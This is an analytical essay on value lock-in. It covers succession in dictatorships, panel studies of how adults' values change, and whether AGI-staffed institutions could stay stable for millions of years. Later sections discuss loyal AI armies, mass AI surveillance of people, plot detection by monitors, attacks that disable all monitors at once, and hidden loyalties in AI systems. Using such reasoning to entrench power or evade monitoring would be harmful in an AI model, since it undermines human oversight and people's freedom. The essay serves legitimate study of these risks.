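Finnveden and colleagues report in their Forethought paper that the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control every important part of human life, were short-lived by nature or by luck. In the extracts in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he notes that Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat, whereas the Soviet Union and China became milder after a leader died. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

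Caplan's best evidence is how quickly policy changed after Stalin died. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that radical changes followed within weeks, and that under Stalin people would have been shot for suggesting them. The party and its institutions were the same as before, so Stalin himself must have made much of the difference. Stalin had a research programme to make himself immortal, and Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that he would still be in power if it had worked. Writing for Econlib (2010), Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on a generation of "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev" who were not ruthless enough to keep power.

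A contributor to *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion on Caplan's blog, suggests that heirs tend to be milder because a founding dictator gets rid of everyone almost as ruthless as himself, leaving nobody like that to succeed him. North Korea might be an exception because a ruling family can pick a brutal heir, though another participant doubts that heredity selects for brutality.

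In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), a podcast interview, the historian Joseph Torigian says that in the struggles among China's leaders, from Mao's time through the 1980s, subordinates were trying to stay on good terms with a suspicious, hard-to-read top leader who kept changing his mind, rather than competing over policy platforms. If so, a leader's death may sometimes free people to act on views they already held, without bringing anyone with new values to power. The leader could also be a source of change while he lived, so an immortal Mao might have stayed in power without holding China to one set of ideas.

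In the interview, Caplan says that totalitarian regimes fail mainly because freer countries exist, not because of succession alone. The freer countries grow richer and stronger, and the regime's elite notices and loses faith. This makes succession difficult, because a regime that shields its future leaders from the outside world falls behind its rivals, while one that exposes them may end up with leaders who no longer believe in the system. A ruler who never died would avoid this problem but would still face the rivals. Caplan's 80% estimate therefore also relies on Stalin having nuclear weapons, which Caplan thinks would have kept foreign powers from forcing Stalin to do anything.

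Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed with Caplan about Stalin in a podcast for 80,000 Hours (2018). He had used a statistical method called a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate, from a database of political leaders, how age affects the risk of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing, the average dictator's time in power rose by only four years, or about a third, from roughly twelve. A new dictator faces a high risk of losing power, which falls as he eliminates his competitors and later creeps up again, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed. Most are brought down by the people around them, who would be just as dangerous if nobody aged.

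Caplan replied that this did not match the fully totalitarian cases. Of those he had mentioned, only Pol Pot's regime in Cambodia fell before its leader died, when Vietnam invaded, though that is a very small sample. But an average over all dictators can also hide the few who matter most for lock-in. Suppose that, without ageing, 98 dictators out of 100 would rule for 12 years each and the other two for 1,000 years each. Those two would account for 63% of the total years of dictatorship. Records of mortal dictators cannot show whether such rulers are possible, because age would have killed them before they stood out. Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that curing ageing would not entrench the typical strongman. It is weak evidence about the most secure ruler in history, and one such ruler governing the whole world would be enough for lock-in.

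### How whole populations change their values

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Part of such a change can happen without anyone changing their mind, because young adults with different views replace older people who die. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. If one adult in 60 dies each year, and 40% of those who die support a reform while 80% of the young adults who replace them do, total support rises by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year.

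To tell it apart from persuasion, researchers have to question the same people several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 questions that the General Social Survey put to the same adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They reasoned that if people revise their views in a lasting way, their second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people have a settled view and only waver around it, the two earlier answers should be equally informative. They fitted this equation to each question:

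expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistent people's answers are. A φ of 0.5 means the two earlier answers count equally, as they would if views were settled. A φ near 1 means only the more recent one matters, which indicates lasting change.

Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the questions, about 40%, showed no evidence of lasting change. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all these switches had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 of the 257 would have repeated their new answer the third time by chance. The actual number was 147, so about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their view for good. That share was below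 1% for most questions and never above 5%.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) checked this result in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, using a different statistical method that draws on all three answers. They analysed each group of respondents separately, giving 536 sets of data. Settled views fitted better in 71% of these and lasting change in 16%, with the rest unclear. Settled views fitted better in every group for 69 questions. Lasting change fitted better in every group for only three, all about habits: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

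Some moral views change within people's lifetimes. Individuals' answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in a period when President Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed greatly in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to cohort replacement. Part of the difference may come from how easily people can discuss a subject. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey questions across eight countries between 1981 and 2020 and found that opinion on the more sensitive ones seemed to change more through replacement. If nobody died, views on taboo subjects might therefore change most slowly.

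These studies probably understate how much people change. Random errors in answering look the same as temporary wavering, and the equation misses any shift that moves everybody equally. The second problem is less serious than it sounds, because a model with no lasting change and no shift in the average fitted 83% of the 536 sets acceptably. But four years is a short time. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, combined data from six long-running surveys and found strong evidence of lasting changes in people over their lives, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

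Small changes add up over very long lives. If 1% of people made a lasting change on some question every two years, about 22% would have done so after 50 years, and more than 99% after 1,000 years. The rate might fall as people got older, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. Still, we can't infer that adults would be stable over four thousand years because they are stable over four.

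Whether very old people would keep their views also depends on why adults' views are stable now. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) describes two explanations. One is that people form their basic outlook while they are young, and it is mostly fixed after that. The other is that their social position and the people around them keep their views stable. If the first is right, people who lived for centuries would mostly keep the outlook of their youth. If the second is right, someone who went through twenty careers and circles of friends might change a great deal, but a ruler who kept the same office and courtiers would not.

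Death also changes who holds senior positions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses because older scientists die, not because they come to accept better ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists lived. After such a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders were already working scientists, so the change did not require a new generation. They seem to have hesitated to challenge the field's leaders while the eminent scientist was alive. This suggests that long-lived leaders could hold back new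 ideas even in a society that kept producing people with such ideas. Sandberg suspects that, for this reason, life extension would do more damage in universities than in dictatorships.

### Minds that do not age

The most direct way to end turnover is to give power to AGI systems, which would not age and whose stored copies would protect them from accidents and assassins. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and made a copy of himself for every seat on the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet state, and for every post in the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

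Copying the dictator addresses Sandberg's objection as well as Caplan's problem of succession. An immortal Stalin would still have had to fear his human colleagues, whereas in MacAskill's example the dictator's colleagues are copies of his own mind. But copying a man's values does not guarantee that the copies will work together. Stalin wanted power for himself, so the copy in charge of the army might want power for *itself*. He was also deeply suspicious of those close to him, and each copy would know that the others were capable of the same purges. The example works better if the copied mind has a goal that doesn't refer to itself, such as upholding a constitution, or if every copy is loyal to one particular original. The copies would also have different experiences in their jobs, which raises the problem of keeping a mind's goals stable as it learns.

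Longer human lives would have a weaker effect. AGI might speed up medical research until doctors could prevent ageing, and the people then in power could stay there. They would still be people who learn, argue and sometimes change their minds. The effect on the wider population might be larger, because there would be fewer young people. If hardly anyone died, births would have to become rare or the population would keep growing. Kiley and Vaisey found 22 questions on which lasting change in people's answers differed by age, and on most of these it was more common among the young. On some, such as whether most people can be trusted, they found no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30. A society made up almost entirely of people over 100 might have very few members who were still forming their outlook.

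### Successors made to agree

Lock-in does not require ending death if each generation can decide what the next one will value. MacAskill expects that most new beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks a lasting dictatorship would then look different from the one in Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, where many people secretly hate the regime. Citizens designed to support a regime would do so sincerely, and if the rulers knew for certain that nobody would ever rebel, they would not need to watch or coerce anyone.

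Values could also be locked in without a dictator. A free society might give its AI systems its own moral views for the same reason parents teach theirs to their children, because it wants them to turn out well. If moral progress works as Planck thought science does, it depends on newcomers who don't start with their elders' assumptions. A society that designed its newcomers to agree with it would lose that source of correction, and it might never notice, because everyone would think its views were right.

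The survey evidence suggests that designed successors matter more than immortality. If adults seldom change their views permanently, most new values come from people whose outlook formed under different conditions. Longer lives reduce the number of such people. Design determines what successors believe from the start, even if generations keep replacing one another at the present rate. Parents and governments have always tried to shape what children believe, but they cannot choose it exactly.

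Giving newcomers the right values at the start may not be enough, because later events affect them. *Generational Imprinting* (Keskintürk, 2026) examined the attitudes of non-Hispanic White Americans towards the police between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed. Younger people turned strongly against the police, but the events also divided people of the same age. Designers would therefore need to control both what their successors believe at first and how they respond to experience. They could test an AI system's responses in advance by running copies of it through many simulated situations, which nobody can do with a child.

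Values can also become more or less common when everyone passes them on perfectly. Suppose two groups of equal size each design successors who share their values, and one group grows by 1% a year and the other by 2%. After a century, the faster-growing group makes up about 73% of the population, although nobody has changed their mind. If the groups share power according to their numbers, society's decisions will change as well. Designing successors would fix which values exist, but keeping the balance between those values would also require controlling how fast each group grows.

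### People who edit their own convictions

People could still change their minds within a single life, but technology might let them prevent that too. Today, people can influence their own beliefs and desires only clumsily, for example by choosing different friends or news, meditating, or taking drugs. MacAskill expects people will probably be able to choose them precisely one day. This would be easiest for digital people, whose beliefs and desires are stored in code or the weights of a neural network, but a good enough understanding of the brain might make it possible for biological people too.

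A religious zealot might choose to become so certain of the faith that no evidence could shake that certainty. A party member might prove loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill worries that ordinary people could come under pressure to make similar changes, such as becoming permanently unable to tolerate views that their community finds repugnant. Some changes would also tend to last, because a person who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to go on wanting this, would have no reason to reverse the choice later.

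A person who lives longer can still change over time, but self-modification could prevent that. A ruler who never aged and who used it this way would need no heir and would not risk a change of heart. But people who think they may be wrong about something important have a reason not to make their present view permanent, and they could use the same technology to become more curious or less biased. The first choices would matter most, because someone who has chosen an unshakeable belief is unlikely to reconsider it later.

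Each technology therefore stops a different kind of change. Immortality keeps the same people in place but lets them go on learning. Design controls what new people start with, and self-modification can stop both old and new people from changing afterwards. A regime with only immortality would probably have values that changed more slowly than those of any regime in history, but they could still change a lot over thousands of years. To keep a detailed set of values for millions of years, it would need reliable control over how minds form and develop. An institution with AI systems in all its important posts might need that control only over its own staff, as long as it could stop everyone else from overthrowing it.

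People could also deliberately maintain turnover. Sandberg proposes term limits, under which nobody could hold the same job for more than, say, a century. In his data, leaders outside dictatorships generally left after one term, or two if they were very successful, and age had little to do with it. A society of immortals could keep rotating its offices and could bring up some of its young without choosing their values. AGI would make human turnover optional, and whoever held power when that happened would have a lot of influence over whether turnover continued.

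## Could an institution run by AI survive revolts, rivals and disasters?

An institution whose goals and leaders never changed could still fall to an invasion or a coup, and most recent autocratic regimes have not lasted long. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) catalogues 280 that existed between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as over when the basic rules about who can lead it change, so one regime can have several leaders. The median regime lasted 14 years. For military juntas and for dictatorships centred on one man, the median was 8 years.

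Regimes outlived the fall of a leader about half the time. For example, after extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Juntas often negotiated their way out of power, but most other regimes that collapsed were removed by force. Of the regimes that ended, invasions, coups, uprisings and insurgencies brought down more than 80% of one-man dictatorships and more than 60% of those run by a dominant party.

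If a regime has the same chance of falling every year, a median lifespan of 14 years implies a risk of about 5% a year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million, about 70,000 times lower. Whole causes of collapse would have to disappear for the risk to fall that far, and better policing or diplomacy would not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues argue in their Forethought paper that AGI could remove most of those causes.

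### How regimes have ended

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. AI soldiers and officials would not have saved either one from an enemy with better AI. A regime is safe from invasion only if it has no serious rivals or if technology makes conquest hopeless. Finnveden and colleagues consider a world government a real possibility. They think its absence until now is weak evidence about the future, because it has been technically feasible for only a short time.

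Richer or stronger neighbours can also change a regime without invading it. Caplan thinks the example of freer countries led the Soviet elite to lose faith in communism. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI staff would help prevent the Soviet kind of change, since officials that want only to serve the regime have no reason to envy life abroad. But Japan's rulers adapted because they saw a threat, and loyal AI advisers would probably have recommended the same.

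A world government would have no neighbours. A reader of Econlib (2005) commented that its subjects would therefore have nothing better to compare it with, and gave ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last without outside pressure. Egypt is a mixed example, because its three thousand years included some thirty dynasties and several foreign conquests.

New technology can favour people with new values. Farming let larger groups live close together, which encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses farming to show that such a change can happen even if hardly anyone wants it. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died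 or took up farming themselves.

Shocks of this kind would stop at technological maturity, when people have made all the major inventions. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill adds that they would become rarer before then, as fewer discoveries remained, and that advanced AI would help rulers foresee trouble and avoid mistakes. But Assadi gives a reason to doubt that technological maturity would be enough. Technology now changes so fast that the practices best suited to one stage have little time to spread before the next begins. If invention stopped, there would be enough time for competition to select the most advantageous practices and eliminate the rest.

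Technological maturity therefore stabilises values only if something else limits competition, such as one coalition's dominance. When rival groups are about equally strong, having values suited to a new technology can decide which one wins. But Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that any invention would let a powerless group overcome a coalition that already dominates the world and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants.

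AI would make the greatest difference to desertion. Rulers rely on officials and soldiers to collect taxes and disperse crowds, and these people can refuse. In 2011, weeks of protest drove Tunisia's dictator, Zine Ben Ali, out of the country. Military and civilian leaders who had supported him then worked together to move the country towards democracy. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone?* that protests threaten leaders because citizens who stop complying make a country harder to govern, and because unrest makes members of the ruling coalition more likely to defect.

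A regime staffed by AI would no longer depend on human supporters. If AI systems ran the power stations, produced the food and kept the accounts, a general strike would not deprive the regime of anything it needed. If they also made up the army, and were aligned with the regime's goal, the army would not change sides. This would eliminate coups by the regime's own supporters, and revolutions that succeed because those supporters stand aside. A rebellion could still succeed if it was strong enough to defeat a loyal army, so to rule that out the regime would also need to be far more powerful than its population.

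Both kinds of protection matter because the threats to autocrats have been changing. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* links a decline in coups since the Cold War to the decline of military regimes, which replace leaders mainly through coups. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but later fell below 10%.

Rulers might get some of this security before AGI. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours warns that better lie detection, through machine learning or brain imaging, could help a regime avoid hiring anyone who is not a true believer, or remove them later. But believers can still lose faith, and the regime would need enough of them to fill every important post.

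If an army consisted of copies of one AI, they would share the same flaws, so a single fault or stolen access code could turn them all against the regime at once. Human soldiers usually desert for their own reasons and at different times, which may give a ruler some warning. With an AI army, the regime would depend less on the loyalty of thousands of people and more on the few who could instruct or alter its AI systems.

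### The case for a dominant institution

Finnveden and colleagues make their strongest claims about a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep it. They assume it can produce as many reliably aligned AI systems as it needs. It could then store copies of these systems all over the Earth, along with everything needed to rebuild, so only a worldwide event could destroy it.

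Few natural disasters are large enough to threaten an institution run by AI, and pandemics would not affect machines. Biological viruses evolve through errors in copying genes, but error correction could make such errors practically impossible in software. The institution would mainly have to stop people from writing computer viruses deliberately.

The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, and it did its worldwide damage mainly through the atmosphere, as a supervolcano would. Dust blocks sunlight for years, so plants die and the animals that depend on them starve. An AI civilisation with nuclear power, or with several years' worth of stored energy, could wait for the sky to clear. A much larger object could melt the Earth's surface, but such impacts are far rarer, and future technology could probably deflect the object.

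An institution that stayed on Earth could last only until the Sun engulfs the planet in 7 or 8 billion years. Long before then, it could move to a few nearby stars, close enough for messages to pass between them in years. It could also settle galaxies too far apart to communicate, if every expedition carried the same error-corrected values and the same procedure for settling disagreements if two branches met again.

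Assadi describes how, if nobody coordinated such an expansion, settlers who used all their resources to produce more settlers might gradually replace those who wanted anything else. The institution would therefore have to check the values of every expedition before it left and prevent anyone else from launching one.

People and unaligned AI systems are more dangerous than asteroids because they can search for weaknesses. At the extreme, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person at all times. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they could probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. If that were enough to run a human-level AI, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual economic output.

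However, the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. One decade at the fastest rate would reduce the bill to about $2.3 trillion a year, and two decades at the slowest rate to about $19 trillion. AGI might also make the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect even constant surveillance to take up only a small part of a future economy, in which AI systems would far outnumber people.

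They doubt that the institution would need to go so far. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from escaping to parts of space that it did not control. It could probably tolerate free speech, because critics could not win over its AI soldiers. But if its AI systems were stable only as long as they never met certain arguments, it might have to suppress those arguments. It might also have to ban AI more capable than its own, since a loyal AI might not understand what a much cleverer one was doing. The institution could still let people change its policies by voting.

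A serious plot against the institution would usually take many steps, and any of them might give it away. If the institution had a 50% chance of noticing each of ten steps, about one plot in a thousand would succeed. With one plot a year, it could expect to last about a thousand years. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million plots, it would have to reduce each one's chance of success to about one in 100 million. It could do this by noticing 90% of suspicious steps, if every plot took at least eight. These figures assume that the chances of detecting each step are independent, but an attack that disabled all the monitors at once would make every later step easy. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralised world could survive might cripple a world that depends on one central system.

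They are most confident that such an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. Over longer periods, it might meet aliens as powerful as itself, which they think is the most likely way for a lock-in to end early. There may also be physical events that nobody can foresee, since people have studied a universe 13 billion years old for only a few hundred years. Eventually, usable energy will run out.

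Assadi points out that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that fraction is 0.1%, and competition could shape the remaining time.

### Stability without a single ruler

Several powers might also settle into a lasting balance. MacAskill suggests that a country could set up an AI-enforced constitution, and that two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way. Both would design all their military and police AI to uphold the treaty, and each would verify that the other had done so.

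Such treaties could remove one of the main reasons rational states go to war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one, so both would prefer any division that gave the stronger state between 50 and 70.

Assadi explains why states may still fail to agree. A state may be unable to prove its strength without revealing secrets. The United States, for example, could hardly prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy. States also cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and everyone expects the stronger state's chance of victory to rise to 90%. The stronger state will then be able to demand at least 80, leaving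 the weaker state at most 20. The weaker state would do better to fight now for an expected 30, unless someone could enforce today's bargain later. Courts enforce agreements between companies, but nobody can do this for sovereign states. AI systems that both states had designed to uphold the bargain might be able to enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues think that groups with different values could use the same method to make a compromise last.

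The difficulty would be verification. Inspectors would have to understand an AI system well enough to detect a hidden loyalty, and find every military system on the other side, including any built in a secret factory. People have sometimes cooperated for a long time without outside enforcement. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. But any of them could see when a boat was in the wrong place, whereas inspectors might be unable to tell a disloyal AI from a loyal one.

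Rivals might also leave one another alone because an attack would be hopeless. This could happen under defence dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Nuclear weapons already give weak states some of this protection. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. In a post for Econlib (2009), Caplan argues that nuclear weapons and strict internal security could have preserved Soviet communism for ever.

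Past defensive advantages were temporary. Attackers eventually overcame castles and trenches, and a state that learned to block nuclear missiles might be able to conquer states that could not. MacAskill argues that an advantage that still existed at technological maturity could last indefinitely, because nobody would invent a way around it.

MacAskill thinks this could happen after people settle in space, if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever first received a star system could keep it, so the initial allocation would have a lasting effect even if some owners later traded or gave away theirs. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the groups with the most power when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could begin soon after AGI. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small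 spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

Under these conditions, many sets of values might survive, each within its own borders, and their shares of the universe would stay roughly the same. Secure borders would not protect a ruler from a revolt at home, so each territory would still need loyal AI staff or some other source of internal stability. It's uncertain whether the most advanced possible technology would favour defenders or attackers.

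### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson disputes much of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He complains that MacAskill combines two very different processes. One is a takeover of the world by an immortal power with stable values, which then prevents any deviation. The other is selection, in which competition among many groups gradually makes the fittest values the most common, without anyone taking control.

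Hanson is right to distinguish a takeover by one power from selection through competition. Only a takeover clearly supports the idea of a pivotal century, because the future would then depend on which power took over. Selection supports the lock-in argument only if early events affect which values win. If competition would favour the same values whatever people did now, their choices would make no lasting difference to values. Nothing would then be locked in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, because the outcome would never have been open.

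Selection is therefore mostly a rival to the argument. Assadi describes three things that could prevent selection from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. If selection always decides the future when all three are missing, the probability that it does so is at least the probability that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. The probability that selection decides the future is then at least 12.5%. Anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

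AI might also weaken selection between groups with different values. If AI systems can serve any goal equally well, these groups could all have equally capable generals and engineers. However, some groups would still spend more of their income on growth and weapons, and they would tend to become more powerful relative to the rest.

Hanson also argues that immortality is not enough to produce a takeover or stable values. Immortals could still compete with one another. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change a great deal. Software does not age either, but its values also change and it "consistently rots". He doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate part that stays the same while everything else changes.

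These examples show that immortal things can change, but they are weaker evidence about an institution designed to prevent change. Firms change partly because new people join them and competitors force them to adapt. Software often stops working because people alter the systems around it. A dominant institution would have no competitors, could staff itself with copies of the same AI systems and could consult the stored originals. Hanson's doubts are more serious for an institution with rivals, which would have to keep adapting to survive.

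Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios might produce the necessary takeover. This is the sudden intelligence explosion, often called "foom", that Bostrom described, and Hanson considers it unlikely. But Assadi describes slower ways one power could come to rule the world.

Governments might unite voluntarily. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can currently do little more than offer or withhold benefits, but global institutions that could impose their decisions by force would amount to a world government. Assadi notes that Hanson himself has argued that national elites could merge into a global elite that becomes something like a world government.

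One country might also outgrow the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. This is probably too high. On these figures, Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to only about 75%. Long stagnation elsewhere could have the same effect, since a coalition that grew by 2% a year while its rivals stood still would grow 17-fold relative to them in about 145 years. Even then, rivals with nuclear weapons might be able to resist, and several countries might speed up at about the same time.

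MacAskill gives a faster scenario in his later essay. He expects AI to accelerate technological progress so much that a small lead could become decisive. Suppose a country's capabilities double in a year, then again in the next six months, the next three months and the next six weeks, and a rival follows the same path one year behind. After about 23 months, the leader's capabilities have grown 16-fold, while the rival's have not yet doubled. This scenario does not require a single AI to overpower everyone, but it relies on the kind of rapid acceleration that Hanson doubts. The slower routes are a better answer to him, although they might take more than a century.

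Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would, in roughly a billion years, face "grabby" aliens, which expand and take over the space they reach. He concludes that MacAskill is not really talking about "forever". Finnveden and colleagues also expect billions of years to pass before humans first see another civilisation, even if they assume aliens are fairly common.

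A billion years is already long enough to support the claim that this century is pivotal. It is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, and far longer than the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues require for lock-in. It might not satisfy MacAskill's more demanding definition, since it would be only 0.1% of the lifespan of a civilisation that lasted a trillion years.

But meeting aliens would not necessarily end the lock-in. If occupied territory is easy to defend, each civilisation could keep its own values within its borders. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never face outside interference again.

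Hanson also objects to MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill wants humanity to spend centuries reflecting on its values before making irreversible choices, and he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules might itself lock in values permanently. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition.

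MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in his book. He calls it the "lock-in paradox" because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. In his later essay, he also says that a world government would lack the outside pressure that has made states change. Hanson's warning is a good reason to be careful with these policies, but it also makes lasting institutions seem more feasible. If he is right, people trying to keep the future open could create one by accident.

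## Would anyone fix values permanently, and could it happen this century?

People might be able to build a lasting institution but never do it, and other forces could determine the long-run future whatever people chose. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that AGI would make lock-in feasible, and they accept that the future may still depend little on early events. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says lock-in is fairly likely to happen, and soon, because rulers with ordinary ambitions could bring it about.

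### Four futures that early choices would not decide

Finnveden and colleagues consider four rival pictures, each of which would weaken the claim in a different way. If humanity were almost certain to die out within a million years whatever it did, any values it fixed would disappear with it. Preventable extinction would not weaken the claim in this way, because preventing it would be one of the early choices that shape everything later.

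Human extinction might not leave the future empty. MacAskill thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty for good after such an extinction. The values of whichever species or aliens came next would matter a great deal, but people today have almost no way to influence them.

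Under Darwinian pressure, intelligent life would spread through space and evolve towards reproducing as much as possible. Who led at the start would make little difference, because the leaders' descendants would either come to value reproduction above all or lose out to others who did. Only an early choice that ended the competition, such as creating a world government, would have a lasting effect on values.

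If moral reflection always led to the same goal, early choices would matter for a while but not in the very long run. A cruel regime might cause centuries of suffering before its rulers worked out what was right. But this convergence requires powerful people to keep reflecting, and a regime could prevent it by banning moral inquiry. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would impose such a ban.

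The last possibility is that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years. Early choices would then change everything that followed, but nobody could make them for their distant effects. People today would be like MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, who could alter the whole human future but had no way of knowing it.

Proving that lock-in is feasible would not rule out any of these futures. The Darwinian future, for example, could come about if everyone had the technology for lock-in but no group was strong enough to use it.

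### Why people might try

Rulers have often tried to eliminate values they disliked. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938. MacAskill thinks such attempts are so common in history that people in power would probably try again once AI gave them better tools.

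These cases are better evidence that rulers want to suppress rival values than that they want to control the distant future. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Both queens wanted one faith to prevail. But most purges protect a ruler from present enemies, and no ruler has yet had a realistic way to plan for the next million years.

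Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to plan further ahead. A president who expects to live for millennia would benefit personally from every extra century of secure power, even without caring about any ideology. MacAskill adds that superintelligent advisers could tell such rulers exactly how to stay in power.

People with better motives might want lock-in because they fear what could replace their own values. A libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with personal freedom, and almost everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill suggests that leaving values open could seem reckless to a democrat who thought fascists might one day take over. A fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. This fear would probably grow once lock-in became possible, because any group that waited would risk having a rival's values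 imposed on it for ever. Each group might therefore try to act first, even if all of them would prefer to wait.

Leaders might also need much more stability just to survive a period of very fast change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

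Wars and revolutions might speed up too. A typical autocratic regime since 1946 has had about a 5% chance of falling in any given year. If ten years' worth of upheaval happened in a single year, that chance would rise to about 40%. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that leaders who only wanted to live out their natural lives in safety might have to make their institutions far more stable than they are now.

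They would do much of the work at the start, for example by setting up central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on the AI systems that run the state. Making the same arrangements last a hundred times longer might then take little extra effort, although Finnveden and colleagues allow that other demands could grow. Some of these arrangements would also have more than one use, since surveillance that catches people making biological weapons can also catch dissidents.

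This reason for seeking stability applies to cautious and decent leaders as much as to tyrants, so it requires the fewest assumptions about who will be in power. But it depends on AI speeding up politics and war as well as research.

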